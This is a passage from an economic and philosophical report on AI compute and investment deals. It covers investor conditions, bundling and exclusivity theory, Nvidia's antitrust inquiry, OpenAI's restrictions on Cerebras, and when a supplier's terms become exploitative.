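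OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, and SoftBank paid the rest in December. The deadline probably affected when OpenAI restructured more than whether it did. OpenAI had already announced that it wanted to restructure when SoftBank made the deal, and its earlier investors wanted this too. OpenAI also gave up its original plan to remove the nonprofit's control, under pressure from state attorneys general and others, and SoftBank still paid.

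SoftBank's condition had a deadline, anyone could tell whether OpenAI had met it, and SoftBank still held half the money. Most safety conditions lack these features. OpenAI also wanted to do what the condition required. A condition requiring something it disliked, such as postponing a profitable model for six months, would be a much harder test of whether conditions change what developers do.

In February 2026, Amazon also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI in stages, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. The Information, a technology news site, had reported shortly before that part of the money might depend on OpenAI listing its shares or achieving AGI. If those became the final terms, they give OpenAI a financial reason to reach AGI sooner, or at least to declare that it has. OpenAI has since postponed its listing until 2027, according to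 Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

### Have investors asked for safety?

The clearest case of a funder paying for influence over safety is a donation of $30 million over three years that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy's head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its work on safety and governance. This gave the funder a board vote and let it see internal decisions, but gave it no right to stop a release. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, was more than 30 times as large.

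Some investors in Anthropic cared about safety from the start. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on AI risk, led its $124 million first round in 2021. KSL's *From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* also notes that the venture firm Spark Capital gained board representation after leading a round in 2023. Neither investor is known to have made funding conditional on a safety test. Dozens of venture firms signed commitments on responsible AI in November 2023, but these were voluntary.

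Developers have done more to bind their investors than the reverse. OpenAI warned investors in its former for-profit arm that OpenAI's mission took precedence over profit and that they should think of their investment almost as a donation. Anthropic's investors accepted a trust that can elect most of the company's board. These terms protect a developer that wants to be careful, but they do not change how a careless one behaves.

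The lack of known examples is reasonable evidence that private contracts rarely contain safety terms. Some may contain terms that nobody has disclosed, but investors often like to advertise their principles, and AI companies would have little reason to hide a promise to test their models.

### Can capital buy caution?

The simplest argument that money can change what developers do is that rich companies can afford to wait. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to train and release its models. He said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" and that a stronger financial position strengthened this resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

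Anthropic's finances give this some support. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The share sale should add about $79 billion, and a private sale of shares to its business partners another $26 billion, for a total of roughly $237 billion. Google's $30 billion and Amazon's $15 billion would add only about a fifth to that, even if none of it had been paid yet. Anthropic could therefore afford a long delay and refuse an investor's demand to hurry, but it could also refuse a demand to slow down.

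Investors will sometimes also fund a developer that expects no revenue for years. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 while saying that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Without pressure to earn revenue soon, the company has one less reason to rush, but this does not show that its research is careful.

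The opposing argument is that funding comes with expectations. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion on its purchases and leases within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. It has about three times that much in cash. But its total commitments are about 13 times the 12-month bill, and it can meet them only if revenue keeps growing very quickly. It could afford to pause for a few months, though a pause of several years looks almost impossible unless suppliers agree to change the contracts.

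Anthropic's prospectus also gives reasons to doubt that money alone will make it slow down. In a critical reading, thezvi concludes that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. However, Hindustan Times reports that the filing disclosed a month-long pause in AI training. Anthropic could evidently stop for a month despite its commitments, but a serious safety problem might require a much longer delay.

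Shareholders cannot easily force Anthropic to act. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, and the trust elects four of the seven directors. Dissatisfied investors can sell once the restrictions on early sales expire, but selling takes no cash from the company. It mainly lowers the share price, which makes raising money through new shares more expensive and makes employees poorer.

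Employees' reaction can matter more than the formal rules. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and investors had no vote. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days. The board had not accused him of a specific safety failure, and many employees were loyal to him for reasons other than money. But the episode suggests that a board with full legal power may still be unable to carry out a decision that would cost its staff a lot of money.

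Growth targets seem the stronger influence at present, since investors have written them into contracts but have rarely, if ever, done the same for safety. Investors could cheaply reduce the conflict between growth and safety. If an outside evaluator advised Anthropic to hold back a model, Google could extend the deadline for its revenue targets by the length of the delay, up to perhaps six months. Anthropic might ask for a delay because it was about to miss a target anyway, so the evaluator would need to publish its reasons. Google would risk receiving some revenue growth a little late, but it would no longer penalise Anthropic for following safety advice.

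## When does bundling or exclusivity shut out competitors?

Conditions on compute and money can also harm companies that never agreed to them. If Nvidia kept its scarcest chips for customers who also bought its networking gear, other makers of networking gear would lose sales. If a chipmaker promises one developer not to supply that developer's rivals, the rivals have one fewer place to buy chips. Economists use the term foreclosure for denying competitors the customers or inputs they need to compete.

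Any large contract takes business away from competitors, so their lost sales alone are weak evidence of harm to competition. Foreclosure, or shutting out competitors, harms customers when the remaining competitors are too few or too weak to keep prices down and quality up. Economists have argued for decades about when foreclosure would be profitable for a company.

### Why bundling may gain a monopolist nothing

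Suppose only one company makes AI processors, and each costs it $10,000 to produce. A customer needs one piece of networking gear for each processor, and several firms sell that gear at cost, for $5,000. The customer would pay up to $40,000 for the pair.

If the company sells only processors, it can charge $35,000 and make a profit of $25,000. If it sells the two products only as a bundle, it can charge $40,000, but the pair costs it $15,000, so it still makes $25,000. Bundling adds nothing because there is only one monopoly profit, and the company can take all of it through the price of the processor.

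Bundling can even reduce the company's profit. If a rival's networking gear is so good that the customer would pay $42,000 for it and the processor together, the company could raise its processor price to $37,000 and earn $27,000, but only if it lets customers buy the rival's gear.

Aaron Director and others at the University of Chicago developed this argument in the 1950s, and it is a good reason not to assume that every bundle is meant to shut out competitors. But it works only if the company already charges as much as customers will pay, its rivals stay in business whatever it does, and everyone who needs networking gear also needs the company's processors.

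The first assumption looks doubtful for AI chips. A supplier that charged the highest price the market would bear would have no queue of customers, yet Nvidia has had to decide who gets chips first. At the worst of an earlier shortage, an H100 chip sold for as much as $90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia gets Justice Department subpoena in escalating antitrust inquiry* (2024). That is far more than large customers are thought to have paid Nvidia. A chipmaker might hold its prices down to keep customers' goodwill or avoid political trouble.

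Suppose the company in the example charges $30,000 for a processor worth $35,000 to the customer. It could collect the other $5,000 by requiring the customer to also buy $5,000 worth of networking gear for $10,000. Other makers of networking gear would lose that sale even if the company had no wish to drive them out.

### Keeping a rival too small to survive

Michael Whinston (1990), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, dropped the assumption that rivals always stay in business. A hypothetical maker of networking gear must earn $600 million a year to pay for designing its next products. It earns $10 million a year from each of its 100 customers, half of whom also buy processors from the company in the example. If that company bundles, the networking firm keeps only the other 50 customers, earns $500 million a year and eventually closes.

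The bundler can then raise the price of networking gear for the other 50 customers, who use another company's processors. Suppose the bundler's own 50 customers preferred the rival's gear, so bundling costs the bundler $1 million a year for each of them, or $50 million. If it can charge each of the other 50 customers an extra $3 million, it gains $150 million.

This works only if the company has market power over one product and its rival in the other has fixed costs so large that losing customers makes it close rather than shrink. Some customers must also buy the second product without the first. If everyone who needed networking gear also bought the company's processors, the company could make the same profit by charging more for processors. The company must also be committed to the bundle, for instance because it has designed the products to work only with each other. Bundling loses money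 if the rival survives, so a rival that expects the company to give up will try to hold on.

In *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power in Evolving Industries* (2002), Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman added a defensive motive for bundling. A firm that succeeds in networking gear today might make processors tomorrow, so a processor monopolist can protect its monopoly by bundling the two products. This motive can apply even when the bundler has no other customers to exploit.

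### Penalties and promises that deter newcomers

A supplier can also keep out competitors through the contract for a single product. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton (1987), in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry*, studied contracts that make a customer pay a penalty for leaving. In a version of their example with dollar figures, a year of compute is worth $100 million to a developer and costs the existing supplier $50 million to provide. A newcomer may arrive later, with a cost equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million. Without a contract, the newcomer wins half the time by charging just under $50 million. The rest of the time, the developer pays the existing supplier the full $100 million, so the developer gains $25 million on average.

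Now the supplier offers a price of $75 million, with a $50 million penalty for leaving. The developer has no reason to refuse, since it still gains $25 million. But a newcomer would have to charge less than $25 million to make leaving worthwhile, so its chance of winning falls from 50% to 25%. A newcomer with costs of $40 million stays out, even though its costs are lower than the existing supplier's. The existing supplier's average profit rises from $25 million to about $31 million. The developer's consent therefore does not show that a contract is harmless to others.

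The example holds only if the developer signs before the newcomer can make an offer, the supplier is unsure of the newcomer's costs, and the parties can't easily renegotiate. If they could renegotiate and a newcomer with costs of $40 million appeared, the supplier could cut the penalty to $30 million and the newcomer could charge $42 million. The developer would save $3 million, the supplier would earn $5 million more than by providing the compute itself, and the newcomer would make a profit of $2 million.

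Minimum purchases can work like such a penalty. To win part of the $110 billion Anthropic has promised Amazon, a newcomer would have to offer compute almost free, because Anthropic owes Amazon that money anyway. But Anthropic buys much more compute than the minimum requires, and SpaceX, which entered the business in 2026, quickly became one of Anthropic's largest suppliers. A purchase commitment deters newcomers only from competing for the demand it covers, and demand has been growing faster than the commitments.

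In *Naked Exclusion* (1991), Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley showed that a supplier may buy exclusivity very cheaply when its customers cannot coordinate. Suppose a new chipmaker needs four of ten developers as customers to cover its fixed costs. If it enters, each developer free to buy from it saves $30 million. The existing supplier offers every developer $1 million to buy from nobody else. A developer that expects the other nine to sign knows that its own refusal won't bring in the new chipmaker, so it takes the $1 million. If all ten expect this, they all sign, and each gives up the $30 million saving.

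This version of the argument depends on developers expecting one another to accept, because they would all refuse if they expected the others to refuse. Ilya Segal and Whinston (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that a supplier can do better by making different offers to different customers. If keeping the newcomer out is worth $25 million per developer to the supplier, or $250 million in all, the supplier could pay seven developers the full $30 million each. That costs $210 million and leaves only three developers free, which is too few for the newcomer.

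This argument holds only if a new chipmaker needs several customers. One may be enough if it is among Nvidia's largest, since any of those could support a new chip. The argument fits small cloud companies and developers better, because no single one of them could keep a chipmaker in business.

### The inquiry into Nvidia's chip allocations

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's conduct since 2024. The Irish Times reported in *US launches Nvidia antitrust probe after rivals' complaints* (2024) that investigators were looking at whether Nvidia charged more for networking gear to customers who wanted to buy AI chips from AMD or Intel. A month later, Bloomberg reported in an article carried by the Los Angeles Times that officials were also asking whether Nvidia gave better supply and prices to customers who used only its technology or bought its complete systems. Bloomberg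 also reported that the department had subpoenaed Nvidia, which Nvidia denied.

In October 2026, Reuters reported that officials had explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. The report, carried by NDTV as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, cited two people familiar with the matter. Groq designs chips for running AI models. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its chief executive and other staff, in a deal that CNA's *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* valued at $17 billion.

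These suspected practices would cause different kinds of harm. Charging AMD's customers more for networking would protect Nvidia's position in processors, while supplying extra processors to buyers of Groq chips would help Nvidia expand into a newer market.

During a shortage, extra processors can be a stronger incentive than a discount. In a hypothetical case, a cloud provider wants 20,000 processors. Nvidia offers it 10,000, or 15,000 if it also takes Nvidia's networking gear. If the provider makes $10,000 from each processor, the extra 5,000 are worth $50 million. A competitor with equally good networking gear but no processors to offer would have to cut its price by $50 million to win the order.

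Nvidia declined to comment on the reported allegation about chip allocations. In 2024 it responded to the wider suspicions by saying that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said he gave priority to customers whose data centres were ready to use the chips immediately, to prevent stockpiling.

Huang's rule could produce much the same pattern as the alleged rule, because a customer with all its networking gear in place is ready sooner, and large customers tend to buy more of everything. Investigators would learn more by comparing two equally ready customers, one with Nvidia's networking gear and one with a competitor's. A sales email promising more processors in return for a networking order would be even stronger evidence, but no evidence of either kind is public.

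Even if Nvidia did tie allocations to other purchases, it might not have shut anyone out. Its competitors in networking include Broadcom, which also helps Google design its AI chips and has plenty of other business. Broadcom can lose many of Nvidia's customers and still afford to design new products, so Whinston's argument looks fairly weak here. It looks stronger for chips that compete with Groq's, because their makers are younger and smaller. Cerebras, one of the best known, had revenue of only $510 million in 2025.

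The investigation was still open in November 2026, when Semafor reported on it without giving its scope, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes* that Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that the department had no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Huang. Blanche was talking about investigations into illegal exports of chips to China, so his remark does not clear Nvidia's sales practices, which the department could challenge in a civil case without alleging a crime. By 6 December it had announced no such case, and NDTV noted that the investigation might never lead to one.

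The department is also investigating whether Nvidia arranged the Groq deal as a licence to avoid a merger review. The Indian Express reported that the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal. Nvidia's spokesperson called the deal an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs. In France, where officials had raised concerns about Nvidia's bundling of software and hardware, the competition authority said in July that its own investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

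### OpenAI's restrictions on Cerebras

In the Cerebras case, the buyer has the leverage. Cerebras makes an AI chip as big as a dinner plate that runs models very quickly. It filed publicly to sell shares on 17 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO*, 2026). In the *Risk Factors* section of its registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the company warned investors that some customer agreements, including one signed with OpenAI in December 2025, restrict it from "supporting, collaborating with, and/or selling certain products and services" to named competitors of those customers.

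The passage does not name the competitors, but it describes the customers Cerebras may lose as major technology firms and leading participants in AI. This warning describes a restriction that already exists, although such sections tend to be gloomy because companies have to warn investors about anything that might go wrong.

OpenAI had a strong bargaining position with Cerebras. In 2025, Cerebras got 86% of its revenue from two related customers in the United Arab Emirates, the technology group G42 and a university. OpenAI then offered a deal worth more than $20 billion for 750 megawatts of computing capacity, according to Cerebras's final prospectus of May 2026. The deal was worth about 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest.

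OpenAI can end some or all of its agreement with Cerebras if Cerebras delivers capacity late or the service is poor enough. If the agreement ends for any reason except OpenAI's own serious breach, Cerebras may have to repay the loan immediately. A small chipmaker facing that risk would be reluctant to do anything that might breach an exclusivity clause.

OpenAI's rivals are in much less danger. They can buy from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and Anthropic's deal with Amazon alone covers up to six times the capacity that Cerebras has promised OpenAI. Cerebras can also build only a limited number of machines at first. If OpenAI's order would have taken nearly all of them anyway, the restriction changes little until Cerebras has capacity to spare.

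The restriction could matter more for services that depend on speed, such as coding assistants. Cerebras advertises speeds up to 15 times those of leading alternatives on some models. If only OpenAI could offer that speed, its rivals might have to spend far more on ordinary chips to get close, or lose customers who will pay for faster service. Groq was another independent source of fast chips, but Nvidia now has a licence to its technology and employs some of its leaders. Together, the two arrangements could leave a developer with few places to buy fast chips, even if each looks harmless by itself.

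Amazon's cloud business has its own agreement with Cerebras, which also includes exclusivity. Amazon plans to install Cerebras machines in its data centres. If it buys enough equipment, it can also buy up to 2.7 million Cerebras shares at $100 each, compared with the $185 at which Cerebras sold shares to the public. If OpenAI's restriction is narrow enough for Amazon to run Claude on those machines, Anthropic could get much of the benefit of using them without dealing with Cerebras directly.

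### How a safety condition can exclude

A safety condition can shut out competitors even if it applies equally to every developer. Suppose a cloud provider requires every developer it supplies to pay for an independent audit that costs $50 million a year. That is 0.5% of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion a year but 50% for one earning $100 million, and the smaller developer will probably close or never start.

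Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983) explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* why a large company might welcome such an expense. A measure that raises a company's own costs can still be profitable if it raises its competitors' costs by more, provided the price the company can charge rises by more than its average cost does.

In a well-known American coal-mining case that reached the Supreme Court in 1965, a small mining company alleged that large ones had agreed with the miners' union on wages that small mines could not afford. The large mines used more machinery and fewer workers, so high wages cost them less per ton.

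Unlike wage costs, the cost of an audit does not grow with output, so a small developer that pays for one has no new reason to raise its prices. The large developer gains only if small ones close, merge or stay out of the market. Suppose ten small developers with total revenue of $1 billion close, and the large developer wins a fifth of that business. If half of the extra $200 million is profit, it gains $100 million, twice the $50 million its own audit costs. If it wins only a twentieth, it gains $25 million and would have been better off without the condition.

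Some evidence suggests that well-intentioned rules can favour large companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites that had to comply with Europe's data protection law in 2018. A week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Most of the overall change had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted longer in advertising. Websites may have preferred large vendors because those vendors seemed legally safer, so the study does not isolate the effect of fixed costs.

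The risk of losing customers usually discourages a cloud provider from imposing an unnecessary audit. That deterrent is weaker in a shortage, when other customers will take the chips, and weaker still if the provider sells its own AI models or owns part of a large developer. Amazon and Google do both. It helps to ask whether they would accept the same audit of their own models.

A condition can still be justified even if some developers cannot afford to meet it. If a model could do enormous damage, other people should not have to bear the risk so that its developer can stay in business. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since a company with plenty of investors and no sales could train an extremely capable model. Exempting small companies might therefore leave the models that most need testing untested.

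It would be better to base the requirement on what a model can do. A developer that adapts an existing model for dentists does not need a $50 million audit, but one that trains a model able to break into computer networks may well need it, regardless of its revenue. To lower the bill for small developers without reducing the testing, the supplier could pay part of the cost, or several developers could share the same evaluators. The whole audit would add 0.5% to a $10 billion compute contract, and a supplier could spread that cost across its customers.

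### What formal models of AI supply chains find

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) presents a mathematical analysis of a company that sells access to its AI model and also sells an application that competes with its customers' applications. The company can make its customers' applications worse by giving them slower or less reliable access. The analysis assumes that there is only one such company, that its customers are identical, and that consumers choose between applications on quality and price.

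The company faces a trade-off:

quality gap = (profit from attracting rivals' users − access fees lost when rivals leave) ÷ cost of providing quality

It treats its rivals worse only if the first amount in brackets exceeds the second. The gap grows when its application is more profitable and when access quality matters more to users. The gap shrinks when rivals pay higher access fees or can leave more easily. Real customers can often choose among several AI models, and Besanson accepts that software for switching between them would weaken the incentive to discriminate.

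The same reasoning applies to cloud providers that compete with the developers they supply. Google might win customers for Gemini by giving Anthropic slow or unreliable chips, but doing so would damage a valuable customer and investment. A chip shortage makes the threat more serious, because Google could rent the chips to someone else and lose little in fees.

In Besanson's two-period version of the model, the company first treats everyone equally to attract customers, then lowers the quality of their access once switching has become costly. Good treatment early in a partnership is therefore weak evidence of good treatment later.

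The paper's figures for particular companies are less reliable. It reports a predicted quality gap of 0.27 for Google, but its formula cannot produce a number that high. In the formula, the profit from attracting rivals' users is the importance of access quality, times the profit margin, times a number that depends on market shares and cannot exceed 0.5. With the paper's inputs for Google, this is at most 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.5, or 0.16, before subtracting any lost fees. The formula then divides by the cost of quality, which changes nothing because that cost is set at 1. This does not affect the basic trade-off, but the paper's ranking of companies and its estimate of $66 billion a year in harm are not good evidence for policy.

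Besanson's economic model also covers restrictions on access made for safety. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about a dozen partners access to a powerful AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Besanson shows that a company's commercial advantage from such a restriction grows with the gap between the restricted model and the public one, and with the share of customers it excludes. But if the restricted model is dangerous, keeping it from most customers may still benefit society. The proposed remedy is for companies to disclose such restrictions and explain how they will widen access. This would make it harder to keep a safety restriction for commercial reasons after the danger had passed.

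*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) examines which policies help consumers when two firms adapt the same supplier's AI model and compete to sell the result. It finds that policies that increase price competition help only when computing or preparing data is expensive. When these costs are lower, falling prices can do more harm than good, because firms earn less from improving their products and so invest less in doing so. Subsidies for compute help only when these costs are low, while policies that promote competition on quality always help. The study does not model exclusivity, but its result about investment is relevant to the best argument for exclusivity.

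### When exclusivity pays for new capacity

A customer may refuse to finance a new factory or chip if its competitors can use the result just as easily. Suppose OpenAI must spend $1 billion on a new chip production line. The chips are worth $1.3 billion to OpenAI if only it can use them, but only $0.8 billion if its rivals can buy them too, because it loses some of its advantage. OpenAI will therefore pay for the line only if it gets exclusive use of the chips. Without that exclusivity, nobody builds the line and the rivals still have no chips to buy.

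But if the chips would be worth $1.1 billion to OpenAI even when rivals could buy them, OpenAI would finance the line without exclusivity. Exclusivity would then raise OpenAI's gain from $100 million to $300 million and deny its rivals a supplier, without adding any capacity.

The evidence on whether OpenAI's $1 billion loan to Cerebras shuts out competitors is mixed. Cerebras had accumulated losses of $905 million by the end of 2025 and had withdrawn an earlier attempt to sell shares. According to *Risk Factors*, OpenAI made the loan to speed up the development and construction of services, technology and manufacturing. Few lenders would have financed such a large expansion for a company with so few customers. Microsoft's early exclusivity with OpenAI has a similar defence, since Microsoft built OpenAI a supercomputer.

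However, Cerebras then raised $5.55 billion from its share sale in May 2026, more than five times the loan. Investors probably paid so much partly because OpenAI had promised to buy over $20 billion of computing. A customer's promise to buy can finance a factory even if the supplier doesn't promise to refuse other customers. OpenAI's loan also earns interest and has to be repaid whether or not OpenAI's rivals can buy chips.

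Segal and Whinston (2000) found in *Exclusive Contracts and Protection of Investments* that exclusivity does not encourage an investment that is valuable only to the two partners. If OpenAI adapts its own models to Cerebras's chips, the work is of little use to Anthropic, so OpenAI does not need exclusivity to protect it. Exclusivity can encourage an investment that also makes the supplier more valuable to others. If OpenAI's engineers help Cerebras improve a chip that anyone could use, then without exclusivity Cerebras might use offers from OpenAI's rivals to demand a higher price from OpenAI.

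Even then, the restriction could be much narrower than a ban on selling to named companies. OpenAI could have first claim on the capacity it paid for, and Cerebras could sell the output of later production lines to anyone. Or the ban could end after two years, or when Cerebras has repaid the loan. A rival that wanted chips sooner could pay OpenAI a share of the original cost.

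## When do a supplier's terms become exploitative?

Bundling and exclusivity mostly hurt companies outside the deal, but a supplier can also use its position against the developer that signs. People can mean quite different things when they call such terms exploitative. The supplier may charge more than it could if it had more competitors. It may wait until the developer has committed itself and then demand more. Or it may take unfair advantage of a developer in trouble, which is a moral complaint. These problems have different remedies. New chip factories would bring down a monopoly price, but they would do little for a developer that has already written its software for one company's chips.

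### Prices that only market power makes possible

Even a seller with no competitors can't charge whatever it likes, because customers buy less as the price rises. If it raises its price by 1%, it earns 1% more on everything it still sells but loses the profit on what customers stop buying. Economists call the percentage by which sales fall the elasticity of demand. At the most profitable price, the gain and the loss are equal, which gives:

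(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / elasticity of demand

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. If it costs a provider $2 to rent out a chip for an hour and the elasticity is 2, its most profitable price is $4. If new competitors raise the elasticity to 5, that price falls to $2.50.

A dominant buyer can do the reverse. By buying less, it pushes down the price it pays, and its most profitable price follows a similar formula:

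(value of the input − price paid) / price paid = 1 / elasticity of supply

The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers increase their output when the price rises by 1%. Suppose a developer is almost the only customer for a specialised chip that is worth $30,000 to it. The developer will pay $20,000 if the elasticity is 2, but has to pay $25,000 if it is 5. A developer as large as OpenAI could therefore exploit a small chipmaker.

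The Cambridge economists Arthur Pigou and Joan Robinson used "exploitation" in this sense a century ago. Under Robinson's definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a buyer exploits workers, or the owners of land or capital, by paying them less than the last unit of what they supply adds to production. This makes exploitation measurable, but it also means that exploitation can't occur under perfect competition, however badly people fare. A wealthy investor who earns slightly too little also counts as a victim, just as an underpaid labourer does.

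The seller's formula can mislead when applied to compute. Once a chip is in a data centre, running it for another hour costs little more than the electricity, but a provider that charged only for electricity would never recover the cost of the building. In a shortage, even a hundred competing providers would charge well above cost, because at a lower price customers would want more chips than are available. A high markup is therefore weak evidence of market power. The evidence would be stronger if a supplier left chips idle to keep prices up, or charged far more to a customer that could not switch than to the rest.

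The philosopher John Locke drew a similar distinction. He thought a merchant could fairly sell corn for more in Dunkirk, where there was nearly a famine, than in Ostend, where there was not. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100. By that reasoning, a supplier can fairly rent out chips at a high price because everyone wants them, but not double the price for one developer because its other data centre has just burned down.

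### Raising the price after the developer has committed

Suppose a year of compute is worth $100 million to a developer. Its best alternative would leave it $30 million better off, so it will pay at most $70 million. The supplier could earn $50 million from another customer and won't accept less. The price will be between $50 million and $70 million, and if the two sides split the difference, it will be $60 million.

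The developer then adapts its software to the supplier's chips, which reduces the value of its alternative to $5 million. If the supplier can reopen the price, the developer would now pay up to $95 million, and an equal split of the gains would set the price at $72.5 million. The compute is no better than before and costs the supplier no more to provide. The supplier can charge the extra $12.5 million only because the developer has committed to its chips, which economists call hold-up.

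At the new price, the developer keeps $27.5 million, less than the $30 million it could have had from its alternative at the start. A developer that expected this would choose the alternative, and the supplier would lose a good customer. Suppliers therefore have some reason to promise in advance not to raise the price later.

The idea owes much to *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978). In the paper's example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher at $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs. Only one other publisher could use the press where it stands, and it would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim poor sales and demand a discount of almost $2,000 a day. The owner can likewise invent breakdowns to demand better terms when the publisher has no other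 press to turn to.

Klein and colleagues stressed that a supplier can exploit a customer without having a monopoly in the usual sense. Hundreds of companies may compete to install a printing press, but afterwards the customer has only one press in the building. Similarly, competition between cloud providers before a developer signs a contract does not protect the developer afterwards.

A developer can also hold up its supplier. If the supplier in the compute example builds a data centre to suit this developer, it might be able to earn only $20 million from anyone else. If the developer has not yet adapted its software, an equal split gives a price of $45 million, less than the supplier needed to make the deal worthwhile. If the developer has adapted its software too, the price is $57.5 million, close to the original price. This partly justifies the huge minimum purchases in Anthropic's contracts.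 They make it hard for Anthropic to leave, but a supplier might not build for it without them.

Customers can protect themselves with a long, fixed-price contract, but Klein and colleagues warned that even a clear contract may not be enough, since a supplier can break it and do great damage before a court acts. The fear of losing future business helps deter suppliers from doing this. Customers also protect themselves by paying for spare capacity or by avoiding equipment that suits only one partner. Anthropic has this kind of protection because it can run Claude on four companies' chips, though this takes a lot of engineers' time.

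No contract covers everything, however. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argued that the owner of an asset decides how it is used in situations the contract does not cover. If a publisher unexpectedly wants a second print run and the contract does not mention one, the owner of the press can refuse until the publisher pays more. The run will probably still go ahead if it is worthwhile, but the owner will get a larger share of the profit. A publisher that expects this has less reason to invest in the book.

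The publisher could buy the press, but Grossman and Hart pointed out that the printer would then lose control and have less reason to invest. So ownership moves the problem but does not always remove it. When Anthropic leases its own equipment under Anthropic Direct, it gains the right to decide unforeseen questions about the chips, but the companies that run the buildings still decide those about power and cooling.

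### Deals that leave both sides better off

A trader meets a hiker lost in the desert and charges $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker survives and the trader profits, but most people would still say the trader did something wrong. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer explained this by pointing out that the hiker is better off than with no deal but worse off than with a fair one.

A fair deal is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why an equal split of the gains is the wrong standard. If the hiker values their life at $1 million, they get 99.9% of the gains from the sale, so by that standard the hiker exploits the trader. The equal split in the compute example is therefore a guess about how bargaining will end, and it does not show what either side deserves.

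Wertheimer's own standard was the price in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side could take advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. If several suppliers could offer the compute in the example, competition would push its price towards $50 million. The original price of $60 million is somewhat above that, and the later price of $72.5 million is far above it. But if compute is scarce for everyone, the competitive price will be high too, and charging that price would not be exploitative by Wertheimer's standard.

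Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* notes that the philosopher Ruth Sample found this standard too conservative. Competitive markets can leave poor people with very little, and Sample thought a fair deal should at least respect their basic needs. The objection is serious when a factory hires workers who have no other income, but much less serious when Google rents chips to Anthropic.

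However, if suppliers always had to offer gentle terms to a developer in trouble, developers would take more risks and expect suppliers to rescue them. A sensible compromise is to let suppliers charge a careless developer more, up to a limit.

Robert Nozick (1969) distinguished threats, which make you worse off than some baseline if you refuse, from offers, which don't. The baseline can be what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion gives Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip one beating in return for a task. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person. Nozick used the baseline that the slave would prefer, so he called the proposal a threat.

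Suppose a supplier tells a developer to pay 20% more or lose its servers. During a fixed-price contract, this is a threat, because the developer is entitled to the old price. After the contract expires, the same demand is only an offer at a worse price. According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout from an ethics course, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt similarly argued against Nozick that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but does not threaten them.

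Nozick also thought that acting within one's rights is not coercive, even when an employer hires workers who would otherwise starve. *Coercive wage offers* (Zimmerman 1981) disagrees, arguing that an offer can be coercive if the person making it has prevented the other side from getting something better. This seems right for compute. If a supplier had used exclusive contracts to cut a developer off from every other source of chips, even a polite offer from that supplier could be coercive.

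Some philosophers doubt that a deal which benefits both sides can be seriously wrong. A supplier is normally free to turn a developer away, and doing so isn't exploitation. If the developer prefers an expensive deal to none, selling to it seems no worse than refusing. Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim. Most writers on exploitation doubt it, but they disagree about where it fails. One could also accept the claim and conclude that refusing to help is sometimes worse than people think.

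The claim applies to fewer compute deals than it might seem to, because it assumes that the supplier has a right to refuse the deal and that the deal harms nobody else. A supplier halfway through a contract has no such right, and a deal may harm others if it shuts out a competitor or speeds up the release of a dangerous model.

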